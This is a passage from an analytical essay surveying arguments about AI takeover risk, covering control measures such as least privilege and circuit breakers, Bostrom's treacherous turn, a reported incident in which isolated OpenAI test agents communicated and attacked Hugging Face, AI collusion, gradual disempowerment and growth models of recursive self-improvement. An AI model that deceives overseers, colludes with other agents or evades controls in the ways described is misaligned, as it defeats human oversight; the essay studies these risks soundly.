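Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into two predictions that, unlike much else in this dispute, can be tested. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible at it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract almost everything the evidence has to offer, and that what remains is mostly unpredictable. They say this is the limit they had in mind, not human biology.

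Grace calls the room for improvement above human level *headroom*. Forks have very little, because they are already about as good as forks can be. But in a contest, such as a takeover, a small advantage over an opponent is valuable however well both sides already play. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

The comparison with tool-using humans is also weak because it counts AI's abilities as part of humans' own. That is correct only while the AI does what people ask. If a government relied on an AI to spot threats and that AI was itself a threat, the AI's skill would not make the government any stronger.

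Intelligence is also only one source of power. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is useful but far from domination. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI may start with none of them. If it works for a company, the company keeps the earnings. Grace doubts the objection that people are too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while by rough guesses an amateur is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone moving at random.

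She also points out that much of the takeover argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, they can do things no individual could, and they seek power, yet few people expect them to end human control. Anyone who expects an AI takeover has to explain what relevant difference there is between AI and corporations. One possible difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the police.

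Grace presents these as gaps that someone may be able to fill, and she thinks some of them probably can be filled. She concludes that disaster from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Why better models change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a better model to a changed society into stages. In *invention*, researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model. In *innovation*, companies turn it into products. In *adoption*, people and firms decide to use those products. *Diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in products, their use or society.

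Electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In medicine, the danger of mistakes slows adoption further. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had developed it using data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help predict sepsis before a doctor spots it.

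Learning from experience is also slower where errors can kill people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but it took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads.

Access to AI spreads much faster than use of it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. These figures predate the agents of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so they say that neither a disappointing new model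 nor a breakthrough should count for or against their view.

Slow diffusion would limit what an AI can reach. If no bank, army or power company has connected a model to its systems, the model would have to break in. But Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument mainly to explain jobs and growth. Their case for safety is largely separate, and they accept in their guide that a reader could believe either argument without the other.

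### Control without watching every action

The case for safety depends on distinguishing a system's *capability*, or what it can do, from its *power*, or how far it can change the world. A brilliant system with no money, no weapons and no way to contact anyone is capable but not powerful. People can therefore restrict a system's power without making it less capable and without first ensuring that its goals match theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that doing this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs.

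Requiring a person to approve every action would cancel out much of the benefit of using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list other forms of control, many of which engineers already use. Under the *principle of least privilege*, for example, an AI agent that pays a company's bills can read invoices and prepare payments but has no access to payroll or passwords. A *circuit breaker* stops all payments if the day's total suddenly jumps, much as stock exchanges can halt trading in a crash. A *fail-safe* leaves the money where it is if the agent breaks down. Monitoring software alerts someone when a payment looks odd, and auditors check a sample every month. Programmers can also use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software obeys a rule, to show that the payment system will never send more than a set amount.

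These measures can work even if the agent is dishonest, but only if it can't get around them. For example, a proof about the payment software offers no protection if the agent persuades a manager to raise the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try out an AI in minor jobs before they trust it with important ones. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Such trials guard well against an AI that blunders, but poorly against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well in minor jobs in order to get the important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, to be solved like others during development and use. Whether they are right depends on how well developers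 can detect deception by a system cleverer than they are.

### Tools that act for themselves

Critics of the "normal technology" view reply that past tools did not act on their own. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay and agrees that the economic evidence so far looks normal. American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he points out that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Recursive self-improvement might give AI abilities that nobody planned. Fuses and circuit breakers also work partly because an electric current doesn't look for a way round them, as an AI might.

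The claim that power comes from tools can also be used against Narayanan and Kapoor. Jon Dron notes in *Just a metatool?* that generative AI systems use tools too, including programming languages, software libraries and web crawlers. If mastery of tools made people powerful, it could do the same for AI. But Dron adds that these systems act on their users' intentions and not their own, which would have to change for an AI to take over.

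Another objection is to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but denies that gradual effects make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect systems that can eventually replace people in much of what they do. If so, they disagree with believers in superintelligence less about how capable AI will become than about how fast that will happen and who will stay in control.

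Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, in laws, institutions and the time experiments take. They barely discuss recursive self-improvement because an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. In a footnote to the guide, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

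In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They stood by their economic argument but emphasised that it does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, which they call resilience, before resorting to limits on which models companies may release. They are writing about human attackers, but an AI acting without permission wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption would then provide little protection, and safety would depend almost entirely on human control of the AI.

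Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not explain what counted as human help or report any check on whether the agents had copied existing code. The researchers still accept that the project adds to growing evidence that agents can work alone, or nearly alone, for very long periods on certain tasks.

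The attack on Hugging Face two months later was harder to reconcile with the original essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. A defender of the essay could agree with Newport that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack. In that case, the controls work when people use them, but a leading developer failed to do so.

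### How the three arguments depend on one another

The arguments from returns, autonomy and cost support one another if returns are low. If extra intelligence added little, few customers would pay much for it, and developers would struggle to finance the next, more expensive model. Owners would also have little reason to let the AI act independently. As Grace argues, if people with AI tools can nearly match an independent AI, owners lose little by keeping a person in charge, and distrust of the AI is reason enough to do so. Supervision also lowers returns, because an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its manager gains little from its speed if it must keep stopping for approval. High costs make supervision easier by limiting the number of companies that governments have to watch.

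If returns are high, much of this support disappears. Investors would pay for enormous data centres, and a company that checked every step would lose business to one that didn't. Cost and supervision would then constrain an AI least when it was most able to take over. If each of the three arguments had a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. But high returns make the cost and supervision arguments more likely to fail, so the true figure could be much higher. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a takeover can give too low a total for the same reason.

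In some respects the arguments work against each other. An owner who has spent a fortune on a system has good reason to give it as much work and as few interruptions as possible. If systems are cheap, more people will own one and some of them won't supervise it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that governments could stop dangerous AI from spreading, because the core techniques are well known, rival states can match the best models within months, and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That is a reason to prefer resilience, but also a reason not to rely on cost. The argument from returns also makes the argument from autonomy matter less, because an unsupervised AI would be much less dangerous if intelligence brought little power. A sceptic can still use both by treating supervision as a fallback in case returns are high.

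To rule out a takeover, each argument has to establish more than sceptics usually claim:

- **Returns.** Even a very large number of copies of the best possible AI would have to gain too small an advantage in hacking, persuasion, strategy and anything else that brings power. Evidence that discoveries get harder or that experiments take time supports only a delay.
- **Autonomy.** Every sufficiently capable AI would have to stay under effective control permanently, including those in laboratories and any that thieves have copied. Evidence that most companies require human approval is much weaker, because one exception might be enough.
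- **Cost.** A superintelligence would have to remain too expensive for every company and government. If it cost a thousand times too much today and the price halved every year, it would be affordable in about ten years.

Much of the evidence from Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor is about speed, so it is stronger evidence for a delay than for a permanent barrier. A delay could still reduce the risk. Grace describes a future in which AI does a minuscule share of the world's thinking at first and does most of it only after several decades. In that future, people have by then had long experience of dealing with AI's attempts to gain power.

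## Views between the two

Many people who study AI risk expect neither near-certain catastrophe nor lasting human control. Some broadly accept the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe but think it is much less likely. Others expect people to lose control to many AI systems over years, perhaps without any of those systems trying to take it.

### A serious risk, but not a certainty

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, roughly 1 to 40 per cent. He was commenting on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Rob Bensinger, an ally of Yudkowsky and Soares, attacks MacAskill's review of their book. MacAskill's own estimate is 1 to 10 per cent. He believes that several researchers, including Christiano, share his general outlook. Christiano's figure of about 50 per cent is above the 1 to 40 per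 cent range, but it assumes that developers build AI as fast as they can.

Much of MacAskill's relative optimism comes from a modest forecast for recursive self-improvement. Once AI does all the work of AI research, his best guess is that one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He gives a much larger jump a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. A slower pace would give people time to use AIs slightly below human level to help make human-level ones safe, then use those to help with the next generation. He also thinks people might be able to live with an AI whose goals are faulty, provided that it dislikes risk and keeps its promises. Such an AI might prefer a reliable deal to a fight it could lose.

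Bensinger answers that once an AI is strong enough, seizing control stops being the risky choice, and the AI has no reason to keep a promise it made when it was weak. He also doesn't expect much from the staged approach, because an AI that can't see that its goals differ from ours is probably not clever enough to solve the problem, and one that can see this may not want to help. He asks what result would convince people like MacAskill that the approach was failing, and how much time governments would then have to respond. Without an answer, developers could keep believing, year after year, that a solution is close.

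Bensinger also applies the argument about long chains to the optimists' case. On his reading of MacAskill's position, a good outcome requires gradual progress, a problem that researchers can solve in time, and competence from careful and careless developers alike. Bensinger finds it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that all three conditions will hold, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replies that the book argues for something far stronger than a 10 per cent chance. He has a point, but the two now disagree less about whether the situation is dangerous than about what to do. MacAskill wants governments to be able to slow AI down, and he supports monitoring of compute.

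His preferred response is to try everything that might help a little. If the risk is 20 per cent and each of five measures independently removes a fifth of whatever risk remains, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 7 per cent. Bensinger would deny that the measures are independent. If they all treat symptoms and not the cause, they will all fail together and the risk will stay close to 20 per cent.

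A range from 1 to 40 per cent could support very different decisions. Someone who believed the higher figure would struggle to justify building a superintelligence at all, while someone who believed the lower one might worry more about delaying cures. MacAskill keeps changing his mind about whether faster progress now would be good or bad. He leans slightly towards good, because an intelligence explosion that began sooner would have less compute and so might go more slowly.

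### Several systems over several years

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, also takes the danger seriously. Like the Astral Codex Ten reviewer, Collier complains that the book depends on a single AI suddenly pulling ahead but barely defends this idea. Most researchers who worry about takeover expect future systems to be similar enough to present ones for today's safety work to be useful. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that most people would call extreme, has several competing AIs that grow more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people many chances to catch them.

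Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump. Bensinger goes further and says that even Sable's story shows gradual progress, and that its abrupt improvement is based on a real one by OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. He suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis might be the next improvement of that size, and an AI has since helped to prove it. But Anthropic's rivals still seem to be only months behind, so an improvement that large need not put one system far ahead of the rest.

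The evidence for smooth progress only partly supports Collier. Christiano probably did more than anyone to popularise the idea, yet in 2018 he gave a sudden takeoff a 30 per cent chance. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and Bensinger says he lost.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Developers train their leading models on tens of thousands of such chips. A limit this low makes sense if one AI could rewrite its own code until it needed hardly any hardware, and if no other system could then monitor or stop it, because the only reliable protection would be to prevent anyone from building that AI. If danger instead comes from several systems over several years, governments can still act after the first one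 appears. They can require tests, investigate accidents and slow developers down when the results are alarming. If capable systems also continue to need a lot of compute, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and don't need to monitor people who own only a few chips.

Some policies could help in one case and do harm in the other. Merging all advanced AI research into one heavily guarded project would leave fewer places from which a Sable could escape. But it would also remove the rival systems that might expose or resist a Sable, and MacAskill warns that extreme centralisation would make it easier for a group of humans to seize power.

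### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a jump in AI ability or an AI that wants power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't work without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. There is no precedent for what would happen if these systems stopped needing people.

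Change would probably begin in the economy. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. AI workers are easy to copy and never get tired, so firms that use them and let them make decisions without waiting for a manager would outcompete firms that don't. Young people would stop training for jobs that AI was about to take, which would speed up the replacement. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. As people earn less, they have less influence over what the economy produces.

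Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than from workers, and might become less responsive to their citizens, as countries that depend on oil revenue often are. A government with automated police and soldiers also wouldn't have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. People could still vote, but AI systems would draft the laws, interpret them and advise the politicians, and few citizens would be able to follow the reasoning.

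Attention is the scarce resource in culture. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read, and act as friends and romantic partners to many of them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney and users posted its outbursts online. The posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

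Using one of these systems to repair another may not be enough to protect people. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people could afford food but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising to keep the rules favourable.

None of this has to make people poorer at first. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of all income would fall from 100 per cent to 2. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. People choose most of the steps, so the process counts as a takeover only once they want control back and can't get it. It also doesn't require a motive, the last link in the chain described earlier.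 The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect wouldn't prevent it, because the process happens through adoption.

The most natural objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that prosperity would hide the problem and that any country that held back would fall behind. Governments have banned profitable things before, such as child labour, but giving up most of the benefits of AI would be a much larger sacrifice, which would make cheating more tempting.

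Influence also depends on more than being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of huge oil income, although it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But the officials and police who uphold those institutions are human, and nobody knows how long the institutions would last if AIs did those jobs.

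Perhaps the owners of the AI companies would remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue against this by citing the English landowners, who started out rich but lost power to industrialists. The comparison only partly fits, because the landowners lost to other people, not to machines. It still suggests that owning older kinds of assets gives little protection in a fast-growing economy, and most people own very little of the AI industry.

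*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that improvement by depriving AI companies of the customers who pay for their data centres, or by bringing in a government that closes the data centres. Unless other businesses and the state had already replaced those customers, the process might stop itself before it became irreversible.

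Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour would not detect gradual disempowerment, because every model could be doing what its owner asked. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes, no single agent or event causes it. Much of the prevention therefore has to happen where society uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

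### Whether rival AIs would restrain one another

If many AIs exist, some might stop the others from taking over. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that AIs with good goals can stay far enough ahead of those with bad ones to keep the bad ones from endangering the world. thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Bensinger says that good AIs restrain bad ones only in stories about the future, and that real chatbots harmed vulnerable users before any other AI protected them. He overstates this, since email providers have long used AI to block fraud, including fraud written by other software, though spam filters don't have to stop systems more capable than themselves.

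Competition restrains an AI when its rivals are about as strong, can see what it is doing and would lose if it succeeded. Even then, competition may not protect people. Siam stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies, but in Africa they and several other powers agreed on rules for dividing the continent. Rivals protect a weaker party when its independence is useful to them, and otherwise they may gain more by dividing what it has.

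A conspiracy among AIs would need all its members to keep quiet. If ten systems are invited to join one, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If they are ten copies of one model that all reason in the same way, the chance is close to 80 per cent. Systems from different developers are therefore a better safeguard than many copies from one. Some of that advantage would be lost if the developers trained on similar data with similar methods, or on the output of each other's models.

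OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face from one another, but they found ways to communicate. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026) that the company knew nothing about the attack until Hugging Face told it, so no warning from any of the agents had reached OpenAI by then. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That is a reason not to describe them as loyal to their own kind, but similar training and a shared task were enough to make them cooperate.

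Rivalry among AIs also offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes firms and governments to replace people. A dozen equally matched systems could prevent one another from dominating the world and still leave humans with almost no say in how it is run.

### The limits of responsible scepticism

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Williams is doubtful partly because extraordinary changes are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He admits that this kind of caution has a mixed record with AI. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance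 of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

He says that none of the arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that believers in imminent superintelligence might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. That possibility alone is a weak reason to act, since almost any strange prediction might be right. An estimate of the risk gives a stronger reason. Suppose a sceptic is 90 per cent sure that the arguments against superintelligence hold, but would put the risk of takeover at 30 per cent if they failed. That sceptic should put the overall risk at 3 per cent or more (0.1 × 0.3), which is within MacAskill's range.

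Williams still expects enormous change, since the best sceptical arguments count only against its speed and scale. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, an interview with Mounk, he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, but stresses how uncertain the details are. Sceptics who agree with him may have more years to prepare than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but they still have to explain how people would stay in control once those years are over.

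## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

The time available to prepare for a superintelligence depends largely on whether recursive self-improvement speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. Economists have studied these opposing effects in other industries for decades, and several have recently adapted their equations to AI. In these equations, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a few numbers that nobody has yet measured well.

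### The growth equations

An *elasticity* is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If a laboratory doubles its staff and makes discoveries 1.41 times as fast, its output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to staff, because 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. With an elasticity of 1, discoveries would come twice as fast, and with an elasticity of 2, four times as fast.

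In 1995 the economist Charles Jones used elasticities to describe how research improves technology:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. In the laboratory above, λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

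In models of AI research, A usually stands for *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a better method achieves the same result with half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have cut training time by a factor of 700 for a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

With a fixed number of human researchers, A's percentage growth never speeds up, and it slows down if β is above zero. An industry then has to keep hiring researchers to maintain its pace. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

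AI could take the place of all that hiring. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that makes this possible. If AI can do the research, the amount of labour is the compute devoted to running AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = CA

A method that halves the compute each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

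Ȧ = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, C is constant and Ȧ is proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate of A then rises over time if r is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β. Research can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for the difficulty.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

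| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | About 23 years | About 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | About 16 days | About 40 months |

When r is 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would finish within

12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

On a graph, A would climb ever more steeply towards a vertical line at that date, called a *vertical asymptote*, and reach infinity there. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case.

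Growth looks similar at first whether r is just above or just below 1. The fifth doubling takes about 16 months if r is 0.9 and about 9 months if r is 1.1, and even at 1.1 the asymptote is 15 years away. People watching the first few doublings in noisy data could easily be unsure whether r was above or below 1.

This model also leaves out most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows but they don't become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model assumes from the start that AI can do all the research, which no present system can do.

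### Why progress cannot become infinitely fast

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI's abilities to become infinite. A mathematical model with an asymptote could still be useful if it described several years of real growth before breaking down. But he found that the usual equations produce asymptotes too easily, because they treat improvement as continuous. Real research proceeds in cycles, because a human or AI has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

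Suppose A starts at 1 and r is 2. In the continuous version, with Ȧ = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If instead each cycle takes one unit of time and adds A² to A at the end, A is only 2 after the first cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite after every cycle. The same holds for any formula in which cycles have a minimum length, because only a finite number of them fit before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

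An asymptote would require the cycles to keep getting shorter. If one cycle took a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. Even if each cycle added only the same small amount to A, A would become infinite within those two years, so the asymptote depends on how fast the cycles shrink, not on how much each one adds.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations of AI can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

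He also lists several limits that could stop the growth. The highest is on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and would face some problems that nobody can predict. There may also be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. Silicon chips and neural networks may each reach their best possible design far below that limit. Some subjects may lack the training data an AI would need to master them. Or the first self-improving AI may have flaws that make it stall early.

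Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI takes over research and shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, it would continue at a steady but very high percentage rate, and finally level off at one of the ceilings. But the lack of an asymptote offers little protection. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Even MacAskill's best guess, three to five years' worth, would leave people only a few months to respond to progress that now takes a year.

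### The demand for evidence

A proof that runaway growth is mathematically possible doesn't show that it is likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the hypothesis rely on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth when they claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

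Bostrom, one of those defenders, calculates how fast a system's intelligence rises by dividing the effort put into improving it by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. He suggests that recalcitrance might halve each time intelligence doubles. If the AI also supplied the effort, and its effort doubled along with its intelligence, each doubling would quadruple the speed of progress. In the notation above, r would be 2.

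Bostrom bases his assumption about recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, on past improvements in hardware and software, which he takes to mean that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that fifty years of enormous hardware improvements have brought ever smaller gains in intelligence, which would mean recalcitrance has been rising. The history of chips also counts against Bostrom, because engineers kept up the pace of improvement only by putting in far more effort.

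Thorstad's claim about shrinking gains is hard to test because it depends on how people measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of a chess program that gains 50 Elo points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.33 each year, which is exponential growth. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Measuring efficiency avoids part of this difficulty, since halving the compute needed for a task means the same thing every time.

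Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration, because λ can be greater than β even when β is large. And a defender of the idea doesn't have to claim as much as Thorstad's definition requires. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, describes only a period of rapid technological progress that begins once AI can contribute to AI research. That could happen without any AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Still, Thorstad is right that someone has to show that λ is greater than β, which can't be done with algebra.

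Intel's history is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop runs away. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 argument by Naam, who pointed out that Intel already improves itself. It uses computers to design chips, and better chips make those computers more powerful. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. AI research differs in one way, because a more efficient AI would let the same computers run more AI researchers, whereas a faster chip didn't give Intel any more engineers.

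### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, tried to measure the loop as it is now. They wanted to know whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it can happen without an asymptote and can stop again after a while. Their condition for it is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

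(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both people and compute. Each has roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability they use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. The remaining number is the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration.

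They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

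Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. However, the gain may have accelerated recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level over the last five points, the recent gain would be 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15 per point, right at the threshold. They have no data to settle this, but they believe the effect is growing.

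The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already exceed. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't work out which correction matters more. The calculation could help organise future measurements, but it depends too heavily on uncertain assumptions to show that the loop is still below the threshold.

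Even a firm result above the threshold might reflect only a brief acceleration. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take 50 hours of compute. If AI makes one stage a hundred times more efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, so training becomes not quite twice as efficient. Further improvements to that stage would make almost no difference until the other stage improved too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results cheaply, and less with work such as the basic design of a model, where a proper test is expensive.

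They therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could keep improving at programming, mathematics and making its own training more efficient while improving much more slowly at work that has no quick test of success. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration alone would not produce a superintelligence, which also needs broad capabilities. But narrow progress could lead to broad progress, for example if an AI trying to raise test scores discovered a method that let models learn new subjects from very little data.

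### Whether compute is a bottleneck

Vinding argues that a shortage of hardware and energy would soon hold back even a million times as many agents writing software. AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, usually written σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for less of one with more of the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, the two are *complements*, like cooks and ovens, and a fixed supply of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

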